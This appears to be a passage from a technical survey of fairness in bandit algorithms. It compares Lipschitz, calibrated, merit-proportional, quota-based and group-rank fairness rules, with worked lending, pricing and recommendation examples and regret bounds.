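| Census income | 74.31% | 76.76% |
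| Job applicants | 54.01% | 57.47% |

Making the rule sixteen times stricter reduced performance by 2.5 to 3.5 percentage points. The experiment provides little evidence of how much performance would fall under a socially acceptable metric, because its distances came from a three-number statistical summary of the records. Nobody had judged whether people who were close by that measure deserved similar treatment.

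### The policy may still change overnight

Xue and colleagues require the policy in each round to be fair, but do not limit how much it can change from one round to the next. In their simulations, a fair coin decides the first 1,244 of 32,768 rounds. In the credit example, someone with a score of 0.1 would have an even chance of a loan in round 1,000 and practically none in round 30,000. Fairness in hindsight forbids this, so a lender that began with a fair coin would have to give everyone at least an even chance from then on.

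Xue and colleagues leave fairness across rounds to future work. CaFE satisfies both kinds of requirement because it applies one Lipschitz rule to all types of people in each phase, but it depends on a finite list of types and models. No algorithm described here satisfies both for continuous contexts with unknown linear rewards.

### Prices that follow willingness to pay

Chen, Simchi-Levi and Wang (2023), in *Utility Fairness in Contextual Dynamic Pricing with Demand Learning*, apply a similar rule to a seller who sets a price for each customer. They compare customers by *baseline utility* $u$, which is how much a customer wants the product, leaving the price aside. It is a weighted sum of the customer's features, with weights the seller must learn. The prices for two customers may differ by at most $\delta_0$ times the difference in their utilities. As in the 2016 rule, the metric comes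 from the learning problem itself. An uncomfortable consequence is that the seller may still charge more, within the $\delta_0$ limit, to those who want the product most, including those who need it most.

When $\delta_0$ is small, the best fair price is a straight line in $u$ that rises exactly as fast as the rule permits. For demand that is linear in price, Chen and colleagues derive the share of the unconstrained revenue that the seller keeps. With $\rho$ for the permitted slope as a fraction of the slope the seller would otherwise choose, their formula amounts to

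$$1 - (1-\rho)^2\left(1 - \frac{(\text{mean of } u)^2}{\text{mean of } u^2}\right).$$

If utilities are spread evenly from 1 to 3, halving the slope costs the seller only about 2 per cent of revenue. The cost is larger when customers differ more.

The rule harms learning more than revenue. Chen and colleagues prove that regret against the best fair policy must grow at least like $T^{2/3}$, and they give an algorithm that achieves this rate up to logarithmic factors. Sellers without the rule can usually achieve $\sqrt{T}$. Learning is slower because a seller that follows the straight line always changes the price in step with the customer's features, so it cannot tell whether sales fell because of the price or the kind of customer. To separate the two, it has to charge prices off the line and lose revenue on them. The seller may change its prices as often as it likes, so the slowdown does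 not come from any promise to earlier customers.

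## Giving each option a share in proportion to its merit

Suppose a music site promotes one of two albums to each visitor. Visitors play album A with probability 0.6 and album B with probability 0.5. Under the 2016 rule, the site may show A to everyone once it is confident that A is better. B's musicians then get no further exposure, even though their album is almost as good. Two papers propose permanently showing B to a share of visitors, but they calculate that share differently.

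### As often as it would turn out best

Liu, Radanovic and colleagues (2017), in *Calibrated Fairness in Bandits*, point out that the 2016 rule is also lax, because it permits a coin toss between an excellent arm and a terrible one. Their rule uses the whole distribution of rewards, not just the average. A policy is *calibrated* if it chooses each arm with probability equal to the chance that its reward would be the highest, with ties broken at random.

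If a visitor could respond to both albums independently, they would play only A with probability 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 and only B with probability 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20. The remaining 0.50 is a tie, in which the visitor plays both or neither. Splitting the ties evenly gives A a share of 0.55 and B a share of 0.45.

Liu and colleagues combine calibration with a smoothness condition,

$$|\pi_i - \pi_j| \le \varepsilon_1 D(r_i, r_j) + \varepsilon_2,$$

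where $D$ is the distance between two arms' reward distributions. For rewards of 0 or 1, their main choice of $D$ is the difference between the two means, here 0.1. With $\varepsilon_1 = 2$ and $\varepsilon_2 = 0$, the albums' shares may differ by at most 0.2. Smoothness alone would allow B to have the larger share, which is why they also want calibration.

Calibration can give surprising results when rewards are not just 0 or 1. In an example from the paper, one arm always gives a reward of 1, and the other gives 2 with probability 0.4 and otherwise 0. Their averages are 1 and 0.8, and their calibrated shares are 60 and 40 per cent. If the second arm instead gave 1.1 with probability 0.6, it would get 60 per cent despite an average of only 0.66, which the 2016 rule would forbid. Calibration protects a slightly worse arm only if that arm often gives the higher reward by chance. If two arms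 always gave 0.60 and 0.61, calibration would always choose the second, which is the outcome Liu and colleagues wanted to prevent.

### Thompson sampling with a second draw

Thompson sampling, an alternative to UCB that dates from 1933, already chooses at random in a similar way. The learner keeps a probability distribution over each arm's true mean, draws one value from each distribution, and chooses the arm with the highest draw. It therefore chooses each arm with the probability that the arm has the highest mean, given the learner's data.

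Thompson sampling picks each option with the probability that it is the best, given the data so far, and that probability approaches 0 or 1 as data accumulate. Suppose a site has shown albums A and B to 100 visitors each, and 60 played A while 50 played B. Thompson sampling then picks A about 92 per cent of the time. With 1,000 visitors per album and the same proportions, it picks A more than 99.99 per cent of the time.

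The algorithm of Liu and colleagues adds a second draw. It uses the drawn means to simulate a visitor's response to each album, then picks the album with the better response. A's share is then about 0.55 with either amount of data, because the simulated responses stay as random as real ones.

This version satisfies the smoothness condition under the learner's current beliefs, but early beliefs can be wrong. To satisfy it for the true distributions, the learner first chooses arms uniformly at random until it has chosen each one often enough. If the tolerance and failure probability are both 0.05, that can take about 6,640 choices of each arm.

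Liu and colleagues measure departures from calibration by *fairness regret*, the total by which arms fall short of their calibrated shares $P_i^*$:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_i \max(P_i^* - \pi_i^t,\, 0)\Big].$$

Always showing A gives B 0.45 less than its fair share in every round, or 4,500 less over 10,000 rounds. Choosing by a fair coin toss each round gives A only 0.05 less than its share, or 500 less over the same period. For $k$ arms, the algorithm's fairness regret is at most of order $(kT)^{2/3}$, up to logarithms. The bound comes from balancing regret of order $k^2/\varepsilon^2$ from the initial random selection against regret of order $\varepsilon T$ from later errors.

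### In proportion to a chosen measure of merit

Wang, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness of Exposure in Stochastic Bandits*, let the designer choose a *merit function* $f$, which turns an arm's expected reward $\mu_i$ into a positive amount of merit. Each arm's share must be proportional to its merit:

$$\pi_i^* = \frac{f(\mu_i)}{\sum_j f(\mu_j)}.$$

If merit is the expected reward, A gets 0.6/1.1 = 6/11 of the visitors and B gets 5/11. The table compares the rules for a site that already knows both expected rewards, with an equal lottery for reference.

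| Rule | Shares for A and B | Expected plays per visitor | Plays given up over 10,000 visitors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 rule, best permitted choice | 1, 0 | 0.600 | 0 |
| Calibration | 0.55, 0.45 | 0.555 | 450 |
| Proportional to expected reward | 0.545, 0.455 | 0.555 | 455 |
| Equal lottery | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.550 | 500 |

Under both newer rules, the site loses at least nine tenths of what it could gain by knowing which album is better. With more albums, the best one gets little more than an equal share of visitors. If one album has a mean of 0.6 and 99 others have 0.5, both rules give the best album about 1.2 per cent of visitors, compared with 1 per cent under an equal split.

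The two rules can also give different shares. With two arms and rewards of 0 or 1, the calibrated share depends on the difference between the means, while the proportional share depends on their ratio. If visitors play album A with probability 0.02 and the other album with probability 0.01, calibration shows A to 50.5 per cent of visitors and proportionality shows it to two thirds. No merit function reproduces the calibrated shares for every pair of means, although Wang and colleagues describe calibration as a special case of their rule.

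### Learning the right shares

Only one policy is exactly proportional, so it is the best fair policy. *Reward regret* is that policy's expected reward minus the learner's. Wang and colleagues define *fairness regret* as the sum of $|\pi_i^* - \pi_i^t|$ over all arms and rounds, which counts both A's excess and B's shortfall. If the site always shows A, its fairness regret is about 0.91 per round, while its reward regret is −0.045. Neither measure includes the 455 plays that the fair policy gives up.

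The two main algorithms are FairX-TS and FairX-UCB. FairX-TS draws a plausible mean for each arm, as Thompson sampling does, and gives each arm a share proportional to the merit of its drawn mean. FairX-UCB considers every combination of means inside the confidence intervals, calculates the proportional shares for each combination, and uses the shares from the one with the highest expected reward.

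This optimism is about the platform's reward, and it can hurt a weak arm. Suppose the platform knows that one arm has a mean reward of 0.9, and the confidence interval for another arm's mean runs from 0.1 to 0.3. With proportional shares, the platform earns an average of 0.82 per round if the second mean is 0.1, but only 0.75 if it is 0.3, because the weaker arm then gets more of the visitors. FairX-UCB therefore uses 0.1 and gives the weaker arm a 10 per cent share, although it may deserve up to 25 per cent.

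With $K$ arms, both algorithms have reward regret of order $\sqrt{KT}$ and fairness regret of order

$$\frac{L}{\gamma}\sqrt{KT},$$

up to logarithms. Here $\gamma$ is the smallest possible merit, and $L$ limits how fast merit can change with expected reward. The bounds for FairX-TS are averages over problems drawn from its prior distribution. When rewards are linear in $d$ features, the corresponding algorithm based on UCB has bounds of order $d\sqrt{T}$ and $(L/\gamma)d\sqrt{T}$.

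These rates are better than $T^{2/3}$ because the learner needs no separate period of exploration. Every arm keeps a positive share, so data about all of them keep arriving. An arm with a small share produces little data, but errors in its estimated merit also shift few visitors. Liu and colleagues have a slower rate, but their smoothness guarantee covers every round, while Wang and colleagues limit only the total across rounds.

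Exact proportional shares satisfy the 2016 rule whenever merit rises with expected reward, but the learning algorithms do not, because they give arms unequal shares based on uncertain estimates. A bound on fairness regret limits how much exposure goes to the wrong arm over the whole run, but it does not guarantee an album its fair share in its first week if the site underestimates it then.

Wang and colleagues prove that every algorithm needs limits on $\gamma$ and $L$. Suppose merit equals expected reward, and two options have mean rewards of either 0.01 and 0.02 or 0.02 each. The fair shares are one third and two thirds in the first case, and equal in the second. If each reward has a standard deviation of about 0.7, 10,000 rounds are too few to distinguish the cases reliably, so any algorithm has fairness regret of at least 0.015 per round in one of the two cases. The same happens if merit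 rises so steeply with reward that a tiny difference in reward produces a large difference in shares.

### Tests on yeast proteins and news articles

The experiments use merit functions of the form $f(\mu) = e^{c\mu}$, where a larger $c$ favours better arms more strongly. One set of experiments uses 2,417 records from a yeast data set, each belonging to one or more of 14 classes. Each class is an arm, and choosing it gives a reward of 1 if a randomly drawn record belongs to that class. With $c = 4$, UCB and ordinary Thompson sampling gave many arms too little exposure after 2,000 rounds. After two million rounds, they gave almost all the exposure to one arm, although another had only slightly less merit. Both FairX algorithms converged to the fair shares.

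With $c = 10$, fairness regret grew roughly like $\sqrt{T}$, much better than the bound guarantees. For means between 0 and 1, this merit function has an $L/\gamma$ of about 220,000, so with 14 arms the bound guarantees nothing for more than a hundred billion rounds. FairX-UCB had especially low reward regret, partly because it violated fairness more than FairX-TS. A simple method that used the current averages and occasionally chose at random did surprisingly well. Wang and colleagues suspect that the randomness of fair shares provides enough exploration by itself.

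They also used records of 45.8 million displays of 271 articles on Yahoo's front page, which led to 1.6 million clicks. The algorithms kept fairness regret low even though readers' interests changed over time. But the average click rate was only 3.6 per cent, and at such rates even $c = 10$ gives a fairly flat merit function. An article with a click rate of 5 per cent deserves only 22 per cent more exposure than one with 3 per cent, so the test provides little evidence about steeper functions.

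### Choosing several at once and seeing only the total

A marketer may pay several influencers and see only how many people they reach together. In *Meritocratic Fairness via K-Shapley Values in Budgeted Combinatorial Bandits with Full-Bandit Feedback*, Sharma, Jain and Dhamal (2026) extend proportional shares to this case. They adapt the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint reward, and define an arm's merit as the average amount it adds to groups that the budget allows.

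Suppose the budget covers two of three influencers. A and B each reach the same 40 per cent of a network, and C reaches a different 30 per cent. A adds 0.4 when chosen first or after C, but nothing after B. A's merit is its average contribution over both possible partners and both orders, which is 0.3, and B's is the same. C always adds 0.3, so all three have equal merit although C has the smallest audience. Each should therefore be in the chosen pair two thirds of the time.

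The algorithm picks a group, then adds its members one by one in random order and records how much each addition changes the total. Its fairness regret is of order $T^{2/3}$ up to logarithmic factors, and Sharma and colleagues prove that no algorithm can improve on that power of $T$. In tests that chose ten members at a time from a 534-member Facebook network, selection frequencies almost exactly matched merit after 100 million rounds. The rival methods did much worse, but most were designed for other goals.

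*Fairness of Exposure in Online Restless Multi-armed Bandits* (2024) points out that exact proportionality can be impossible when the learner chooses several arms at once. If it chooses two of three arms with merits 6, 1 and 1, the first arm would need a selection probability of 1.5. Sharma and colleagues assume that no arm's merit is large enough to cause this.

### Who chooses the merit function?

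The choice of merit function largely determines the result. For the two albums, $e^{2\mu}$ gives A 55 per cent of visitors, $e^{10\mu}$ gives it 73 per cent, and $e^{50\mu}$ gives it more than 99 per cent. A platform that picks the function itself can therefore call almost any preference for the leading album fair. *Fairness and Privacy Guarantees in Federated Contextual Bandits* (2024) lets each cooperating learner use its own merit function, so the same item can have different fair shares for different learners.

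Thorsten Joachims, a co-author of the 2021 paper, later criticised this aspect of the approach with Saito in *Fair Ranking as Fair Division* (2022). They write that nobody has given a principled reason for making exposure proportional to merit rather than, say, to merit squared. They also argue that the benefit an item gets from exposure, such as clicks, matters more than the exposure itself. In their example, a platform shows one of two items to each of two users. The first user's interest in the items is 0.8 and 0.3, and the second user's is 0.5 and 0.4.

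| Policy | First user sees item 1 | Second user sees item 1 | Benefit to item 1 | Benefit to item 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest total interest | always | always | 1.30 | 0 |
| Exposure proportional to merit | always | 30% | 0.95 | 0.28 |
| Equal lottery | 50% | 50% | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| Highest product of benefits | always | never | 0.80 | 0.40 |

Proportional exposure leaves item 2 worse off than an equal lottery. Saito and Joachims instead maximize the product of the items' benefits. Here, that leaves both items better off than the lottery does, and neither would do better in the other's place. This works because the two users have different tastes. If all visitors were alike, as in the album example, any policy other than the equal lottery would leave some item worse off than the lottery does. Their method also assumes that users' interests are known, whereas a bandit algorithm has to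 learn them.

Any merit function also needs a sound measure of merit. *The Role of Relevance in Fair Ranking* (2023) tested click-based measures on three data sets and found that they may fail some basic requirements, including consistency and comparability. Proportional shares at least limit the damage from small errors. If biased ratings lower the estimated merit of one of two equally good arms from 0.7 to 0.6, its share falls only from 1/2 to 6/13.

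### Whether the permanent loss is worth it

Under these rules, a learner loses reward even when it already knows every mean. *Fairness in Ranking under Uncertainty* (Singh, Kempe and Joachims, 2021) avoids this by justifying randomness by uncertainty about merit. It proposes that if A is at least as good as B with probability ρ, a fair policy should treat A at least as well as B with probability ρ or more. The paper argues that it would be very unfair always to rank a product with 3.9 stars above one with 3.8 when each has only ten reviews. In the example above with 100 visitors per album, B has about an 8 per cent chance of being better, so it should get about 8 per cent of the exposure. Ordinary Thompson sampling satisfies this principle, and the loss of reward disappears as the learner becomes certain.

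On that view, B's permanent 45 per cent needs a different justification. One is that merit means how well an arm does on a particular occasion, which stays uncertain however much the learner knows about averages. Another is that creators have a claim to exposure. A third is that the platform may benefit in the long run. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) describes a platform where a popular creator gets 200 of every 210 views and a niche creator gets the other 10. If creators tend to leave when their share falls below a tenth, the niche creator almost certainly leaves, and the users who valued that work lose it. The bandit models above leave this effect out because they assume that every arm stays available.

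Personalisation weakens the case for permanent shares. If each creator is the best choice for some viewers, as Zhang and Wang assume, all of them keep an audience even under a rule like the 2016 one. Wang and colleagues reply that personalisation can also be winner-takes-all, since a news feed can learn a reader's favourite kind of article and show nothing else.

Introducing fairness measures early may matter as much as choosing the right long-run shares. *The Order of Recommendation Matters* (Jaoua, Pagan and colleagues, 2025) simulates a platform that compares new items in pairs, in a planned order, before recommending them widely. These comparisons made fair outcomes for creators much more likely and kept users satisfied, but helped less on platforms where past recommendations had already favoured some creators.

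Proportional shares suit exposure because a platform can divide it. Of a million visitors, album B receives about 455,000, and its musicians can earn a living from that. An employer cannot divide a job this way. If two applicants would succeed with probabilities 0.6 and 0.5, the employer would have to draw lots and turn away the stronger one 45 per cent of the time, despite knowing which one was stronger. That applicant gets nothing from having had a 55 per cent chance, and may never apply there again.

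## How constraints on groups differ

The rules so far compare one applicant, or one option, with another. Group fairness compares statistics, such as selection rates, between whole groups.

### Equal rates and fair choices

Suppose that groups A and B each contain 100 applicants and that the lender may approve any number of them. Qualified applicants will repay and unqualified ones won't. The table shows four sets of deliberate decisions, with the figure for A first.

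| Qualified in A, B | Who gets a loan | Selection rates | Share of the qualified turned away | Wrong decisions | 2016 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50, 50 | The 50 qualified in A and the 50 unqualified in B | 50%, 50% | 0%, 100% | 0%, 100% | Broken |
| 50, 50 | Everyone in A, nobody in B | 100%, 0% | 0%, 100% | 50%, 50% | Broken |
| 50, 50 | 25 qualified and 25 unqualified people in each group | 50%, 50% | 50%, 50% | 50%, 50% | Broken |
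| 60, 40 | Exactly the qualified | 60%, 40% | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% | Satisfied |

In the top row, selection rates are equal even though the lender rejected every qualified applicant in B and approved unqualified ones instead. Adding more statistics doesn't necessarily help. In the third row, all three statistics are equal, yet in each group the lender rejected 25 qualified people and approved 25 unqualified ones.

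The bottom row shows the reverse failure. The lender makes no mistakes and wrongs nobody by the 2016 rule, but its selection rates differ by 20 points. To equalise them at 50 per cent, it would have to reject ten qualified people in A and approve ten unqualified people in B. More generally, the 2016 rule requires one chance $p$ for all the qualified and one chance $q$, no higher than $p$, for all the unqualified. Equal selection rates then mean

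$$0.6p + 0.4q = 0.4p + 0.6q,$$

which holds only if $p = q$. The lender can satisfy both requirements only by giving everyone the same chance.

Group statistics also depend on the choice of groups. Suppose half of each group are women, and the lender approves only the men in A and the women in B. Selection rates are 50 per cent for both groups and both sexes, but no woman in A and no man in B gets a loan. *Survey on Fair Reinforcement Learning* lists this problem, known as *fairness gerrymandering*, among the objections to group measures. A designer can treat each combination of characteristics as an additional group, but Binns (2019), in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, points out that the number of combinations soon becomes unmanageable and that testing them all may lead to overfitting.

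Ben-David, Gourdeau and colleagues, in *What's Individual About Individual Fairness?*, argue that an individual notion of fairness should rest on comparisons, and that finite evidence should be enough to show any violation. If everyone's true qualifications were known, a rejected applicant in the top row could point to one approved person who was less qualified, but a single pair of people would not be enough to show that two groups' selection rates differ.

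### Equal benefit for two groups of users

A recommendation system can be fair to the items it shows or to the people who see them. Huang, Labille and colleagues (2020), in *Achieving User-Side Fairness in Contextual Bandits*, protect the people. Their example is a system that recommends educational videos, where the reward is how much a student learns. If $\bar r^{+}$ and $\bar r^{-}$ are the average rewards of two groups of students so far, the constraint is

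$$\big|\,\mathbb{E}[\bar r^{+}] - \mathbb{E}[\bar r^{-}]\,\big| \le \tau,$$

where $\tau$ is a tolerance.

Their algorithm, Fair-LinUCB, adds a term to the UCB score of each video. It records which group is ahead overall and how much each video has given to each group. If women are ahead, videos that have helped men more get a larger bonus than videos that have helped women more. The bonus for video $a$ is

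$$\frac{\gamma w}{2}\,(1 + F_a),$$

where $F_a$ lies between −1 and 1 and is positive for videos that favour the group that is behind. The designer sets the weight $\gamma$, and $w$ is the smallest confidence radius among the videos.

Huang and colleagues used census records of 5,000 adults as stand-ins for students and combined them with 100 real YouTube videos. They invented the reward, which depended on the video's rating, the student's education and whether the student and speaker were of the same sex. The table shows average rewards for 2,000 test students, with $\gamma$ set to 3.

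| Videos with male, female speakers | UCB: men, women | Fair-LinUCB: men, women |
|---|---|---|
| 30, 70 | 0.802, 0.839 | 0.819, 0.819 |
| 50, 50 | 0.824, 0.812 | 0.709, 0.709 |
| 70, 30 | 0.824, 0.795 | 0.784, 0.783 |

With 30 male speakers, the algorithm closed the gap by raising men's rewards and lowering women's. In the other two cases it lowered both groups' rewards, which the constraint permits because it concerns only the difference between the averages. Huang and colleagues note that another value of $\gamma$ might have lost less reward in those cases. With 30 male speakers, a weight of 2 left a gap of only 0.004 and gave students a higher average reward than UCB did. Hiding gender and the features most correlated with it only reduced the gap from 0.037 under UCB to 0.035.

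The algorithm's theorem bounds regret but does not bound the gap between groups. With $\gamma$ at 3, the regret bound is 2.5 times UCB's and still grows like $\sqrt{T}$. This bound implies that the gap can return. Regret compares the learner with a policy that always shows each student the best video, so if regret per round shrinks to zero and both groups keep arriving, each group's average reward must approach what its best videos would give. If those averages differ, so will the groups' rewards. The formula for the bonus also suggests that the gap can return, because $w$ shrinks as the learner gathers data. The experiments kept one factor in the confidence radius fixed and ran for only 5,000 rounds, so they do not show whether equality would last.

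The constraint also guarantees nothing to any individual student. Huang and colleagues motivate it with the example of Alice and Bob, who have the same profile apart from gender, but Alice receives a reward of 0.60 and Bob receives 0.80. The group averages could still be equal if another woman received a higher reward than another man.

### A guaranteed share for every arm

Quotas set a floor under how often the learner chooses each arm. Patil, Ghalme and colleagues (2019), in *Achieving Fairness in the Stochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problem*, give each arm $i$ a fraction $r_i$ in advance, and require that after every round $t$

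$$\lfloor r_i t \rfloor - N_{i,t} \le \alpha,$$

where $N_{i,t}$ is the number of times the learner has chosen the arm and $\alpha$ is a tolerance. Each fraction must be below $1/k$, since Patil and colleagues consider it unfair to guarantee any of the $k$ arms more than an equal share. Unlike a proportional share, a quota does not depend on merit.

Their method, Fair-Learn, works with any bandit algorithm. Before each choice, it computes each arm's shortfall, $r_i t - N_{i,t}$. If any shortfall has passed $\alpha$, Fair-Learn picks the arm with the largest one. Otherwise the bandit algorithm chooses. A shortfall grows by less than $1/k$ per round, so an arm that has just passed $\alpha$ has about $k$ rounds before it breaks the constraint. At most $k$ arms can be past $\alpha$ at once, so Fair-Learn has time to pick them all. The guarantee therefore holds with certainty in every round, even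 if the learner doesn't know the number of rounds in advance.

Quotas also provide some of the exploration that a learner needs. In the earlier example, two classes of borrowers repay with probability 0.9 and 0.6. If each class has a quota of 10 per cent, the weaker class receives at least 1,000 loans over 10,000 rounds, more than the roughly 819 that UCB needs at most to learn that it is worse. The regret of Fair-Learn with UCB against the best policy that meets the quotas is then at most about 1.3 repayments. This bound stops growing with $T$ once the quotas exceed the exploration that UCB needs.

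Regret against the unconstrained optimum is much larger. Each forced loan loses 0.3 repayments, which adds up to 300 over 10,000 rounds and 30,000 over a million. UCB alone would lose at most about 370 over a million. Raising $\alpha$ reduces the loss, but to bring regret over a million rounds down to UCB's order, the lender would have to tolerate nearly 99,000 missed loans, which would practically abolish the quota.

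A quota can protect groups or individuals, depending on what the arms are. Patil and colleagues cite a US government lawsuit that accused Facebook of discrimination in housing advertisements. If the two arms are men and women, the quota guarantees each group a share of the times an advertisement appears, regardless of which women or men see it. If the arms are workers on a crowdsourcing site, the quota guarantees each worker a share of the tasks.

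When a quota forces the lender to choose a class it knows is worse, the lender gives that class a probability of 1, which breaks the 2016 rule. The lender could satisfy both the rule and equal quotas by using a lottery. Once it knew which class was best, it could give every other class a 10 per cent chance in each round and the best class the rest. The quotas would then hold only on average, a weakness that Patil and colleagues find in an earlier method that set minimum probabilities.

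### Equal error rates depend on who arrives when

Blum, Gunasekar and colleagues (2018), in *On preserving non-discrimination when combining expert advice*, consider a learner that combines existing predictors, each of which makes errors at the same rate in every group. For each applicant, the learner sets the probability of following each predictor, then sees the applicant's true outcome, even after a rejection. If applicants were random draws from one population, the learner could identify the best predictor, follow it and remain fair. Blum and colleagues ask what happens when the mix of applicants can change over time.

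*Equalized odds* requires the learner to reject the same share of qualified people in each group and to accept the same share of unqualified people in each group. Suppose applicants are split evenly between two groups, and the learner has two predictors. One rejects everybody, and the other is wrong slightly more than a quarter of the time for any applicant.

| | Qualified in A | Qualified in B | Error rate of "reject everybody" | Error rate of the other predictor |
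|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of the run | half | none | 1/4 | just over 1/4 |
| Second half of the run | half | all | 3/4 | just over 1/4 |

Any learner with low regret must reject nearly everybody in the first half and then switch. It turns away nearly all the qualified applicants from A who come early and about 25 per cent of those who come late, for an average of about 62.5 per cent. The qualified applicants from B all come late, so the learner turns away only about 25 per cent of them. Over the whole run, the two groups are the same size, have the same share of qualified members, and differ only in their order of arrival.

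This learner ignores group membership, but Blum and colleagues prove that using it does not always help. In their second construction, one group makes up less than 49 per cent of applicants, and an adversary makes its members qualified only in rounds when the learner is almost certain to reject them. If that group is 20 per cent of applicants, a low-regret learner rejects about 99 per cent of its qualified members and at most about 62.5 per cent of the other group's qualified members. This construction is weaker evidence about real lenders, because the adversary must react to the learner's probabilities and no more than about 1 per cent of the smaller group is qualified.

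A different constraint, *equalized error rates*, requires the learner to make wrong decisions equally often in each group, counting both wrongful rejections and wrongful approvals. The learner can achieve this by running a separate copy of exponential weights for each group. Each copy ends up with nearly the same error rate as the best predictor for its group. Since every predictor is equally accurate in all groups, the learner's error rates are also nearly equal. With ten predictors and a permitted gap of 5 percentage points, the guarantee holds once about 33,000 people from each group have applied.

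Each group needs its own copy of the learning algorithm. If a single copy learns from group A which predictor is right, and members of group B arrive just as the other predictor becomes right, the algorithm errs on B until it adjusts. Blum and colleagues repeat this pattern so that the algorithm makes almost no errors on A and errs almost every time on B.

Equal error rates across groups also require that the learner not be too good. More adaptive algorithms can outperform every fixed predictor by switching when a different one becomes best. In one example, an adversary makes any learner wrong at least half the time on group A, while group B's outcomes follow a simple pattern that changes once. An adaptive algorithm makes few errors on B, so its error rates on the two groups differ. Exponential weights errs about half the time on B, which makes it fair. As in the video experiment, the error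 rates are similar because the learner does worse on one group than it could.

Blum and colleagues have in mind settings such as medicine, where they consider it wrong to experiment on one group to improve care for another. They acknowledge that the constraint does not suit every task, and give the example of a racist admissions officer who admits everyone from one ethnic group and nobody from another, as in the second row of the first table above.

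### Ranking people within their own group

Even if the meritocratic rule applies only between members of different groups, it still compares raw expected rewards, so the 60 and 40 per cent selection rates above remain fair under it.

Grazzi, Akhavan and colleagues (2022), in *Group Meritocratic Fairness in Linear Contextual Bandits*, change the measure of merit instead. They argue that rewards may not be comparable between groups, either because injustice has lowered one group's rewards or because the groups do different work. Citation counts, for example, vary greatly between academic disciplines. They therefore compare *relative ranks*. If a member of group $a$ with features $x$ has expected reward $\langle \beta, x \rangle$, that person's relative rank is

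$$F_a(\langle \beta, x \rangle) = \Pr\big(\langle \beta, X_a \rangle \le \langle \beta, x \rangle\big),$$

where $X_a$ is a random member of the same group. A policy is *group meritocratic fair* if it always selects a candidate with the highest relative rank.

Suppose one candidate from each of two groups applies in every round. Expected performance is spread evenly from 0.4 to 0.9 in group A and from 0.3 to 0.6 in group B. A candidate from A with an expected performance of 0.65 is halfway up the group, so their rank is 0.5. A candidate from B with 0.54 has a rank of 0.8. The fair policy picks the candidate from B, but the 2016 rule would forbid favouring them.

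The rule produces equal selection rates without a quota. If the rewards in a group have a continuous distribution, the ranks of its members are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the candidates are also independent, each of $K$ groups has a $1/K$ chance of supplying the top-ranked candidate, even if every member of one group would outperform every member of another. The rule also preserves order within groups, because a better candidate always has a higher rank than a worse one from the same group.

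### Learning ranks without exploring

The learner doesn't know the weights $\beta$ or the distribution of rewards in each group. Grazzi and colleagues measure its progress by *fair regret*, the sum over rounds of the difference in rank between the best-ranked candidate and the one it chose. Choosing A's candidate in the example adds 0.3. Their algorithm, Fair-Greedy, does the following in each round:

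1. It estimates the weights by ridge regression on the people it selected in the first half of the run so far.
2. It uses these weights to predict rewards for all candidates from the second half, including those it rejected.
3. It ranks each current candidate by the share of earlier candidates from the same group whose predicted rewards were no higher.
4. It selects the candidate with the highest estimated rank and breaks ties at random.

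For instance, if 150 of 200 earlier candidates from B had predicted rewards no higher than the current candidate's, the estimated rank is 0.75. The algorithm can count rejected candidates because it needs only their features. It estimates the weights from one half of the data and the ranks from the other, so errors in the weights are independent of the people used to compute the ranks. It also adds a little random noise to the weights to make exact ties between predictions unlikely, which the proof requires.

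Greedy algorithms usually get stuck, like the lender that never explored. Fair-Greedy does not, because even when its weights are wrong, some member of each group will rank highly within that group. Averaged over all possible histories, each group has exactly a $1/K$ chance of selection in every round, so the algorithm keeps receiving data about all of them.

With high probability, its fair regret over $T$ rounds is at most of order

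$$K^3 + \sqrt{dT},$$

up to logarithms, where $d$ is the number of features. The $\sqrt{dT}$ term comes from errors in the weights and in the estimated distributions, both of which shrink like $1/\sqrt{t}$. The $K^3$ term covers an initial period before the algorithm is sure to select every group often enough. With four groups and a failure probability of 0.05, the constants in the proof make that period longer than 150,000 rounds.

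The proof assumes that candidates from different groups are independent and that each group's distribution of rewards is continuous and stays fixed. It would not cover a group whose members gain skills because employers start hiring them.

An extension allows any mix of groups among the candidates. The fair policy then selects candidates from every group at about the same rate, so a group that supplies 5 per cent of the candidates gets about 5 per cent of the places. The regret bound is worse when some groups are rare, because the learner sees few of their members and takes longer to estimate their ranks.

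### What ranking within groups costs

In the example with two groups, the fair policy earns an average of about 0.617 per round, while always choosing the better candidate would earn 0.659 and choosing at random would earn 0.55. Over 10,000 rounds, the fair policy therefore earns about 420 units less than always choosing the better candidate, even when the employer knows everything. Grazzi and colleagues prove that, for any two groups whose reward distributions differ, the fair policy's ordinary regret has a positive probability of growing in proportion to $T$.

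A simulation compared Fair-Greedy with a version of UCB and a uniform lottery on four groups with different reward distributions. Over ten runs, Fair-Greedy's fair regret grew more slowly than $T$. Its ordinary regret grew in proportion to $T$ but was lower than the lottery's.

In a test on US census data, ten candidates from the six largest ethnic groups applied in each round, and the reward was a linear estimate of each person's income. Fair-Greedy had the lowest fair regret of the methods that had to learn both the weights and the distributions. It selected roughly the same percentage of candidates from each group, while UCB and an ordinary greedy algorithm selected smaller percentages from four of the six. A second test, with one man and one woman per round, gave similar results. Versions of Fair-Greedy given either the true weights or the true distributions did better still, and having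 the weights helped more.

These experiments show that the algorithm can learn ranks, but not that within-group ranks are the right measure. In the two-group example, ranking treats a performance of 0.3 in B as equal to 0.4 in A, and 0.6 in B as equal to 0.9 in A. The weakest candidates in B therefore get a credit of 0.1 and the best get 0.3. If injustice had lowered everyone's performance in B by 0.1, the weakest candidates would get the correct credit and the best would get three times the correct amount. Ranking also gives a member of B who grew up with every advantage the same credit as an equally strong member of B who had none.

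### Whether the two kinds of fairness really conflict

Binns describes an employer who adjusts a model that favours men. A man who is then not invited to interview complains that women with very similar qualifications were invited. Binns argues that this is not a clash between two principles of fairness. The principle of treating like cases alike does not determine which features make two cases alike, so someone has to decide, and that decision can reflect the same concern about unearned disadvantage that motivates group fairness.

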